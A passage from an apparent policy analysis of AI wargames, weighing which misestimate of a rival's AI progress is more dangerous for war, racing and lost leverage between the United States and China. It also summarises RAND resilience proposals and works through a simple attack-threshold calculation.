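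The games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and completed written forms were available for only 17 of the 43 games. Nearly half the games took place in Britain, so the "Chinese" decisions were often Western players' guesses about what China would do. Players also learned from the rules that transformative AI was coming, which real leaders may not believe. The games did not compare teams given inflated estimates of a rival with teams given low ones, so they cannot show which error is worse.

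### Which error is worse, and for whom

The answer differs by outcome, and also depends on whether the leading or the trailing side makes the error.

| Outcome | More dangerous error | Whose error matters most | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between nuclear powers | Overestimating how soon the rival will gain a decisive advantage | The trailing side's | Both sides and their neighbours |
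| Racing | Overestimating the rival's progress or determination | The leader's | Everyone, if unsafe AI causes a disaster |
| Loss of leverage | Underestimating the rival | Either side's | The government that made the error |

The trailing side has the most to gain from stopping the other's project. Since the United States is ahead, war may be more likely to start because China overestimates American progress than because the United States overestimates China's. American companies that boast of imminent superintelligence to attract investors could encourage China to make that mistake. The balance may be different for states without nuclear weapons, because an opponent that underestimates them may expect an easy victory, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

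A race worsens most when the leader overestimates its rival, because the leader could otherwise slow down without falling behind. A trailing government that overestimates the leader might race harder, give up or ask for an agreement, so the effect of its error is harder to predict.

A government can lose leverage by overestimating or underestimating a rival, but it usually loses more by underestimating. Washington's high estimate of Huawei helped justify selling H200s to China, and Washington may have given away an advantage for too little in return. But it could stop later sales, while a government that finds it has fallen a year behind cannot recover the lost time by changing a rule. The rival gains from either error, as long as the error doesn't lead to war.

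Some RAND researchers would rather limit the harm from all these errors. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that states race because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and disruption. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

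If resilience reduced the loss from a rival's breakthrough, L, from 10 to 4, and attacking still meant a loss of 2, the threshold for attacking would rise from 20% to 50%. Officials who put the chance of that breakthrough at 30% when it was really 10% would have no reason to attack. If they underestimated the rival and the breakthrough surprised them, they would lose 4 instead of 10.
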